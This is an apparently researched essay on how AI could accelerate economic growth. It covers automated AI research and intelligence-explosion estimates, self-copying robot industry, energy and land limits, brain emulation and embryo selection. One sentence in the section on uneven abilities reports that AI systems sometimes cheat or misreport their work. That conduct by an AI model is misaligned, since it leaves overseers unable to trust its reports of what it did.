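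Both reviews were about hypothetical AI. Since then, AI has become able to do a substantial part of research, at least in some fields. The nonprofit METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that it had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubled every six and a half months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

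AI has also solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. They can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

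AI companies use their models in much of their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the companies' figures. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

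These abilities are uneven. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so companies can train a model by letting it make many attempts and rewarding the correct ones. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test. It might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas.

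### How AI research could speed itself up

AI research could form a feedback loop of its own. Researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, who then find further savings. The computing power needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, by the measure used in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). This loop could move much faster than one that depended on new chip factories, because a company can use improved software almost immediately.

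Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI matches expert AI researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could do the work of at least several million such researchers, compared with the thousands these companies employ now.

Progress then accelerates only if efficiency doubles more than once each time the total research done so far doubles, as in the general condition for accelerating growth. This number of doublings, called the returns to research effort, is below one for the economy as a whole but around five for computer chips.

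*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects estimates for software. The last column below roughly illustrates what each estimate would mean if AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips. It assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months and that twice as many AI researchers make progress twice as fast.

| Software measured | Returns to research | Range | Time for the fifth doubling |
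|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 14 months |
| Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7 months |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 5 months |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 4.5 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 2 months |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but only the range for language models is entirely above one. Using central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about 18 months if there were no other limits.

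For all these estimates, it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from more staff and how much from more computing power for experiments, because both grew roughly threefold a year at leading AI companies. If much of it came from computing power, adding only AI researchers would achieve less than the table suggests.

### Two requirements for acceleration

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, separates two kinds of improvement that most earlier models combined. Efficiency is how much work AI gets from each chip on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do slow the research down. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. Progress therefore accelerates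 only if both improve fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and from how research tasks vary in length. In the main estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed one for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli also ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and progress accelerated in 49 per cent of the runs. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The runs do show that efficiency is the more doubtful of the two requirements, and that better measurements of it would do more to settle whether progress accelerates than better data on anything else in the model.

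Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure AI's ability with Epoch AI's index and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from seeing little clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point. Productivity would have had to rise at least ninefold for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration.

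The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true return even further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points could hide much larger gains from the latest models, and the researchers believe the return is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is good evidence that progress had not become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

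### Chips, experiments and waiting time

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 100 large experiments a week. If it adds a million AI researchers, it can still run only 100, although it will probably choose them better.

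How much a shortage of chips for experiments would matter depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest models. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but other improvements work only at large scale, and nobody has settled the question. Tadepalli's model does not include a chip shortage, and its figure of 49 per cent would presumably be lower if it did.

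The time each round of improvement takes is a separate limit. In the simplest models, progress becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time needed for each round shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and better methods could shorten this, but probably not to zero. Ord therefore thinks it more likely that progress would speed up as AI took over from people, then continue at a high but steady rate, and finally level off as the AI approached some limit.

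Progress could still be very fast under such a limit. If each round took a month and doubled the AI's efficiency, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord's argument is a strong reason not to take infinite output literally, but it gives little reason to expect slow progress.

Other loops could add to the one in software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent. It gives about 65 per cent for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and 80 per cent for one in which AI helps to make more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include the links between fields of research and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In their simulation, output becomes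 infinite within six years if AI does only 5 per cent of research in other fields but all software research, which it does not yet do.

People may also decide to slow the process down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### From faster discovery to faster growth

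A mathematical proof is complete once a computer has checked it, but a new drug or battery has to work in a laboratory, pass trials and go into production before it raises anyone's income. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up a field of research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

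Suppose a research project takes 60 weeks of reading, programming and analysis, plus 40 weeks of laboratory work. If AI does everything except the laboratory work instantly, the project takes 40 weeks instead of 100, so progress is two and a half times as fast. A cleverer AI can improve on this only by making experiments more informative, so that scientists need fewer of them. The speedup would be larger in mathematics, which needs almost no laboratory work, than in cancer research, which needs a great deal.

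MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, but they too expect it to be uneven. They think progress will be fastest in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics. Official procedures can add delays. In the United States, a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice.

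However, a delay does not necessarily reduce growth permanently. Suppose drug trials take eight years and AI starts producing ten times as many good drugs to test. Patients see no difference for eight years. Then ten times as many new drugs arrive each year, provided hospitals can run ten times as many trials. The lasting limits are the number of patients, doctors and laboratories, and the need in some research to finish one experiment before designing the next.

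We can use the idea-production function to estimate roughly how much more research it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. If β is 3 and research effort grows by 3 per cent a year, technology reaches 2.7 times its present level in a century. To reach that level in ten years, the world would have to do about 64 times as much research as it does today, on average. If researchers duplicate so much of one another's work that quadrupling the effort only doubles the pace, the figure is about 540 times.

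AI might supply that much thinking. Sixty-four times today's number of full-time researchers would be about 600 million, and a single company's chips could soon run several million copies of a model. But the research effort in the equation also includes laboratories, instruments and test sites, which running more copies does not create. A century of progress in ten years therefore seems much more likely in software than across the whole economy.

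Faster progress in only a few fields would have a limited effect on growth. If AI raised productivity growth from 1 to 10 per cent a year in industries that account for a tenth of spending, the cost-share rule implies that the economy's growth would rise by 0.9 percentage points. If it lasted, that increase would be close to the Industrial Revolution's in percentage points, but it would fade if these products became cheap and people wanted little more of them. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could improve rapidly at AI research, and at other work that is easy to check, without becoming equally useful elsewhere. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which about 90 per cent reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

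AI can also raise output by doing ordinary office work. In the earlier example of 100 equally essential tasks, output could double once machines took over half of them. If that half were all the mental work, and the change took ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth over that decade, an extraordinary increase. But once everyone had moved to physical work, output would depend on how much physical work they could do.

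Even AI companies depend on slow physical work, because they need new data centres and power to run them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

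## Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Copying an AI model onto another computer takes minutes, but somebody has to build, house and power the computer. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that gains from better software and chip designs will eventually level off. After that, the supply of AI systems can double no faster than the supply of chips and power stations.

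Most other production also involves moving matter. Manufacturing, mining and construction provide about a quarter of the world's GDP and jobs, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and farms, lorries, kitchens and hospitals also depend on manual work. Trammell and Korinek's models imply that automating research alone might not be enough to transform growth.

### The doubling time of a machine economy

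An industrial system that makes its own machines has a doubling time. This is how long it takes to build a second copy of everything it contains, including mines, power stations, factories and robots, while replacing whatever wears out.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example that starts with a single robot. It costs $100,000 and does a job that pays $50,000 a year. Because it works almost around the clock, it does as much as five people on 40-hour weeks, which is worth $250,000 a year. Power, computing and wear cost $25,000, which leaves $225,000, so the robot pays for itself in just over five months. If its owner spends part of this surplus on more robots as the money comes in, then:

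Doubling time in years = 0.693 × cost of a robot ÷ (yearly surplus × share reinvested)

This is the capital growth equation applied to one kind of machine. If the owner reinvests half the surplus, the number of robots doubles in 0.62 years, or about seven months.

But a robot also needs machinery and buildings to work with. The last column below assumes that each new robot requires another $400,000 of these, roughly what the average American worker uses today, and that the surplus per robot stays the same.

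| Share of surplus reinvested | Doubling time, robots only | Doubling time, robots and plant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 months | 18 months |
| Half | 7 months | 3 years |
| One fifth | 18 months | 8 years |

The surplus in this example depends on human wages, but the price of physical work would fall as robots multiplied. So the calculation shows how eagerly investors would buy the first capable robots, but it is a poor guide to how fast the whole system could keep growing.

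### Estimates from industrial data

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider automated factories that can copy themselves in two years, about as long as many real factories take to build. If three quarters of them make more factories and the rest make other goods, 100 factories become 175 after two years, and the number doubles every two and a half years. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued that robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves faster, about once a year. Before that, they thought, AI directing human workers might raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

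The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. Other official data show how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of Binder's technical essays on the subject, combines these figures using a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised:

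Output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + (growth rate × equipment needed for that output)

The equation has to hold for every industry at once. If steelworks expand faster than the factories that use steel, the extra steel piles up. Only one growth rate allows all the industries to grow at the same pace, and it is the fastest the system can sustain.

Binder assumes that machines can do every job but that technology otherwise stays the same. The model sets the price of a robot at $30,000 and allows for construction delays and more expensive mining. If factories run at the pace they could manage in a national emergency and all output is reinvested, output doubles every 1.2 years. If factories run nonstop, it doubles every nine months. With a plausible amount of consumption, these doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years. Data for other rich countries give similar results.

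Today's economy, limited by its workforce, reinvests far less. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces old equipment. Binder's calculation is good evidence that present manufacturing methods would not prevent very fast growth once machines could do all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* suggests that growth could be faster still, since automated factories could leave out everything that factories now provide for human workers.

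One reader of the first essay doubted that makers of advanced chips could double their output every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the system needs, so the industry could spend more to make up for long lead times. But a small share of costs doesn't show that an industry can expand quickly. Advanced chips require some of the world's most complex machinery, which comes from very few suppliers. The tables also group simple and advanced chips together in broad categories.

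Binder's estimate is also of physical output, not GDP. GDP could grow much more slowly, because spending shifts away from goods that become cheap, as Baumol described. American farms, for example, now account for less than 1 per cent of GDP.

Binder argues that even if one task in 20 required people, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, by the same arithmetic as the earlier 100-task example. This assumes that people can learn the remaining jobs and are willing to move to them. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, objected more broadly that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That depends mostly on whether robots become capable enough.

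### Robots in 2026

Most working robots still do a narrow job. Factories had 5 million of them in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Firms installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would mean growth of about 7 per cent a year from 2026. Sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, grew faster, by 24 per cent to almost 250,000, according to another IFR release.

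Humanoid robots matter more for this argument because they could take over jobs designed for people. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 differ. Yu (2026) reports shipments of more than 22,000 in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), the head of a Chinese industry body reports more than 40,000 for Chinese robots alone. Both figures exceed the estimated total for all of 2025.

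These robots do little useful work so far. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that most were still in laboratories and showrooms in October 2026. People's Daily (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* that Chinese garment factories are trying out robots that separate pieces of fabric. This is hard because the robot distorts the cloth if it grips too tightly and drops it if it grips too loosely. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

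Binder thinks robots are limited by control rather than hardware. Since the late 1940s, people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material, and amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-part hook. An AI that could do every remote job, including engineering and animation, should be able to operate a robot well. This is a strong argument about what such an AI could eventually do, but Binder accepts that current systems are not close to this ability.

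Even if robots suddenly became capable enough, manufacturers would need time to build them in large numbers. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculations needs six planetary reducers, gearboxes that lower a motor's speed to increase its force. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million reducers a year, enough for 500,000 robots if all of them went into humanoids. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

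Ten million robots a year, each doing the work of five people, would add the equivalent of 50 million workers annually. At that rate, matching the world's roughly 900 million industrial workers would take about 18 years. But Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out robots that help build more robots, which would make production accelerate.

Binder's model of the start-up period includes this feedback, but growth still starts slowly. Total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and two more to double again. Investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper.

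### Fruit flies, duckweed and bacteria

Some living things copy themselves much faster than any factory can. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a population of fruit flies, which have brains, senses and limbs, can double its mass in less than a week. Duckweed, a floating plant, can do so in under two days, and one species of bacterium in less than ten minutes. They suggest that robotic industry might eventually double in days or weeks, but they do not claim to know how fast it would grow.

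These examples show that complex machinery can reproduce quickly, but they are a poor guide to how fast factories could do so. A fruit fly eats food that other organisms have made, and the fastest bacteria grow in a rich broth, whereas a self-copying factory would have to start with rock, air and sunlight. Organisms also consist mostly of water and carbon compounds and need no refined metals or computer chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* notes that even the fastest algae, which live on sunlight and double every couple of hours, cannot generate electricity or carry energy over long distances.

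MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the comparison could also understate what is possible. Engineers can build a power station before the factories that will use it, but organisms cannot evolve through steps that leave them temporarily worse off, even if the end result would be an improvement.

### Molecular manufacturing

The most extreme proposal for self-expanding industry is molecular manufacturing. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny "assemblers" that could build objects, including more assemblers, by guiding chemical reactions with atomic precision. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) replaced free-moving assemblers with a desktop factory, in which molecular conveyor belts and arms would make small parts and larger machines would join them. Drexler calculated that the factory could produce roughly its own mass every hour.

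Self-copying is essential to the original idea because atoms are so small. A single assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to build 12 grams of carbon. But if it could copy itself, 60 doublings would produce about a billion billion assemblers, which together could do the same job in less than a millisecond.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He said that controlling a reaction would require handling many atoms at once, and that an assembler's "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they picked up. Drexler replied that the design had no such fingers. An assembler would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins,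 already do.

In a 2003 published exchange, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler said that the proposed factories would work without water or enzymes. Smalley's "fat fingers" objection does not refute that design, but ribosomes do not show that it would work either, because the factories would use different chemistry under different conditions.

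A committee of the US National Academies examined the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006) and neither endorsed the proposal nor ruled it out. It found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such systems, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

Chemists have since built some of the parts, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that can copy itself from simple chemicals. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order. The machine took about 12 hours to add each one, while a bacterium's ribosome adds around 20 a second. In 2017 researchers at New York University made small rafts of folded DNA that copied a pattern, doubling the number of copies in each cycle and producing more than 7 million in 24 cycles. But the researchers supplied the DNA pieces ready-made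 and controlled each cycle with heat and ultraviolet light.

Energy would limit even a perfect assembler. Separating carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram. A square metre of solar panel with 30 per cent efficiency collects about 5 megajoules a day in an average location. A carbon machine that weighed a kilogram for each square metre of panel would therefore need at least six days to gather the energy to copy itself. Drexler's hourly rate would require a much lighter machine, an outside power supply or raw materials that already contain a lot of energy.

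### Energy, minerals, land and heat

The same constraint applies to ordinary industry. If a solar panel takes a year to return the energy that went into making it, a solar-powered economy cannot double in much less than eight months, even if nothing else requires energy. Binder estimates that an all-electric economy using today's solar technology would take about 17 months to double, compared with seven months for a similar economy running on fossil fuels.

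Future solar systems might remove most of this delay. Today's panels are heavy largely because they have to last for decades. Binder outlines a thin design that lasts only a year but generates the energy needed to build it, including storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, in about ten days. With the factories that make it and the delays between steps included, the power system could double in roughly two to three weeks. The design relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make on a large scale. Binder also thinks robots and chips, which have long supply chains, may take longer to double than the power system.

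Minerals would become harder to extract, but mining is only about 1 per cent of American output, so even large cost increases would slow growth only slightly. Copper is one of the tighter constraints. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that expanding energy use a hundredfold with ordinary solar farms would take 20 billion tonnes of it, three times what geologists expect to find in all deposits. They suggest that better mining could extract copper from ordinary rock. This is doubtful on Binder's figures, because common minerals hold their copper so tightly that extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium is a more promising solution, since it is abundant and can replace copper in most wiring. Binder's thin solar design also needs less than a fifth as much copper per unit of power.

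MacAskill and Moorhouse say that sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times the energy the world uses today. That seems much too optimistic. They count 500 watts of sunlight per square metre and ignore losses in the panels, whereas Binder's figures imply about 40 watts of usable power. At that rate, a hundredfold expansion would take about 30 per cent of the world's land, although electricity does more useful work than the same amount of energy in fuel.

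Nuclear power would need far less land but would release more heat. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and using a hundred times as much as today would add about 4 watts per square metre across the Earth's surface. That is about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

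The table shows how soon an economy would meet these limits if its use of energy and materials grew as fast as its output.

| Limit | Size of economy (today = 1) | Years if it doubles yearly | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil reserves largely used up | 4 | 2 | 5 | 70 |
| Copper ore close to the lowest usable grade | 10 | 3 | 9 | 116 |
| Waste heat from nuclear power equals a doubling of carbon dioxide | 100 | 7 | 18 | 233 |
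| Solar panels cover all land | 330 | 8 | 22 | 293 |

Oil and copper would run short after a few doublings, but both have substitutes, so shortages would probably slow growth rather than stop it. The limits set by heat and land are harder to avoid. Covering the oceans as well as the land would allow fewer than two more doublings, and halving the energy used per unit of output would allow only one more. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that solar farms in space could in principle supply over a billion times today's energy, but industry would first have to expand beyond the Earth.

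On Earth, physical output could therefore double every year for about a decade at most. That would still make it hundreds of times larger, far more than the increase of at least tenfold that Binder says would give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American. Better medicines, designs and software could keep raising the value of output after that, but its growth would again depend on how quickly people or machines found new ideas.

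## Brain emulation, human enhancement, longer lives and cheap energy

People might also get more new ideas from human minds by copying brains onto computers, selecting embryos that will grow into more able adults, or keeping researchers healthy for longer. Cheap energy would not add researchers, but it is also an obvious candidate for raising growth because coal played a part in the Industrial Revolution.

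### Copying a worker

A brain emulation is a computer model that behaves like a particular kind of brain because it reproduces the same internal processes. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation of the writer would have the memory, or report that it had none.

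An emulation of a skilled engineer could do any mental work the engineer could, and its owner could run more copies by buying more computers. Emulation would therefore meet the hardest condition on the checklist, that investment can increase the supply of a substitute for human work, although physical jobs would still require robots.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, calculated what machines of this kind, including emulations, could do for growth. In plain form, the formula for long-run growth is:

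(Technology growth + labour's weight × population growth + computers' weight × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − weight of computers and other capital)

In Hanson's model, labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. He assumes that technology improves by 1 per cent a year, population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and computer prices halve every two years. The economy then grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can replace workers, computers take over labour's weight, which raises their own to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

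The first row below is Hanson's example. The others apply the same formula to slower falls in computer prices.

| Computer prices halve every | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% | 5.5 years |
| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

(These are logarithmic rates. In ordinary terms, 45 per cent is about 57 per cent.)

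Nearly all the acceleration comes from the continuing fall in computer prices, which suddenly affects a quarter of production. In the last row, copying workers adds little by itself, partly because Hanson cautiously assumes that doubling every input would less than double output. The doubling time would fall below six months if all the weights were a fifth higher, and would be 27 months if some jobs, with a weight of 0.05, remained open only to people.

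Hanson later predicted much faster growth, with the economy doubling every month, according to the headline of *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em*, Economic Rockstar's interview about his 2016 book. This prediction is closer to his extrapolation from hunting, farming and industry than to this model, and it shares that extrapolation's weaknesses.

### From a fly's brain to a human one

To build an emulation, researchers have to record the activity of a living brain, map the wiring of a dead one and fit a computer model to both. Mapping has advanced furthest. Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026 a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to photograph the nervous system, which is the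 size of a poppy seed, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

A human brain has 86 billion neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the cost of mapping a brain at $16,500 per neuron for the first worm, in the 1980s, and about $100 per neuron for small animals today. Researchers would have to cut this to one cent per neuron to map a human brain for around a billion dollars.

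Costs could keep falling quickly, because much of the expense has been people's time. A person can take 40 hours to correct the computer's tracing of one mouse neuron. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome estimated that such corrections would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a whole mouse brain. Software has since reduced this work by a factor of about 80, and Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough to map the whole brain.

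But a map of the wiring is not enough to emulate a brain. In 1986 scientists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, and they still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons for a few minutes while the worm is held still. Without better recordings, modellers have to guess how strongly each neuron responds to the others. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, but they inferred the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed.

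Most current models also leave out learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for minutes but could not form new memories. It would be almost useless as a worker and even less useful as a researcher. To model learning, scientists would need to know how connections change over hours and days, but the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue, so they cannot capture the same connection twice.

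Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains and would not have any particular person's memories or skills. It might therefore need an education before it could do a job.

A brain emulation would also be expensive to run. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation at normal speed would need 20,000 chips of the kind AI companies bought in 2023. At an illustrative $20,000 each, the chips for one worker would cost $400 million. Trammell and Korinek's model implies that a machine able to do any job is worth buying below about $850,000. If chip prices halved every two years, the cost would fall to that level in about 18 years, so hardware might no longer be the main obstacle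 by the late 2040s.

AI will probably supply copyable mental work well before then, and emulations would add little to an economy that already had it. They would matter most if AI proved permanently bad at some essential part of research, since a faithful emulation of a good scientist could do whatever research the scientist can.

### Choosing embryos

Genetic enhancement would raise the ability of researchers rather than their number. In embryo selection, a couple undergoing in vitro fertilization has several embryos tested, and doctors implant the one with the best genetic score for some trait. Shulman and Bostrom calculated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points on average, as reported in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016).

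Shulman and Bostrom use a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points for the differences between siblings that embryo selection could exploit. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 points. Each additional embryo adds less, and choosing the best of 100 would add only about 19 points.

The calculation assumes that doctors can tell which embryo is best. A real genetic score is an imperfect guide, and the expected gain is proportional to its correlation with the trait. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that researchers simulated the embryos of real and imaginary couples. They predicted a gain of about 3 points from choosing among ten embryos and 2.5 from choosing among five, which is a more realistic number of embryos for IVF.

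Larger genetic studies should improve the scores, but only up to a limit. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the maximum gain from the usual type of score at 9 points when choosing among ten embryos, while *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at about 6. IVF reduces the gain further because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using the scores available in 2016 and the success rates of two groups of real patients, Gwern expected average gains of only 0.4 and 0.7 points.

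Suppose every couple used embryo selection, their children gained 6 points, and each point made a researcher 3 per cent more productive (an illustrative figure). Once these children made up the whole research workforce, research effort would be 19 per cent higher. If β is 3, technology would end up about 6 per cent above its old path. To keep growth higher, rather than raise the level of technology once, parents would have to repeat the gain in every generation. Research effort would then grow by an extra 0.6 per cent a year, and technology by an extra 0.2.

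The rise in average IQ may understate the benefit if most important discoveries come from a few exceptional people. If IQ follows a bell curve, raising the average by 6 points means about three and a half times as many people score above 145. If these people did nearly all the research that mattered, technology would eventually be about 50 per cent higher. But that requires almost all parents to use IVF, and Gwern doubts that IVF would ever account for more than about 10 per cent of American births.

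Another reason for caution is that average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the 20th century, yet economic growth in the most technologically advanced countries did not accelerate. This is only weak evidence, because psychologists disagree about how much of the rise was a real gain in ability, but it makes a large effect from a few more points seem less likely.

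All of this would also be slow. A child born in 2027 would finish a research degree in the mid-2050s, and that generation would take another 40 years to replace everyone already at work. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects within 50 years.

They thought a second technology could change this. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less instead of a human generation. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says this could raise a trait by several standard deviations; for IQ, each is 15 points. The main obstacle is making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Genetic scores might also stop predicting anything for embryos so far outside the range of living people. People born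 from the final embryos would still need about 25 years to become scientists.

Gene editing doesn't need many embryos, but intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. As Gwern notes, a high genetic score often includes variants that only sit near the ones that affect intelligence, and copying these into an embryo would achieve nothing. Each edit also risks damaging other genes. *How to Make Superbabies* envisages engineered children who could do Nobel-level research and live decades longer than others. This would require far more safe edits than doctors can make now.

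### Longer working lives

Longer healthy lives would give researchers more time to use what they know. This extra time has become more valuable as training takes longer. The economist Benjamin Jones found that the typical age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their main contributions rose by about six years over the 20th century, largely because they started later.

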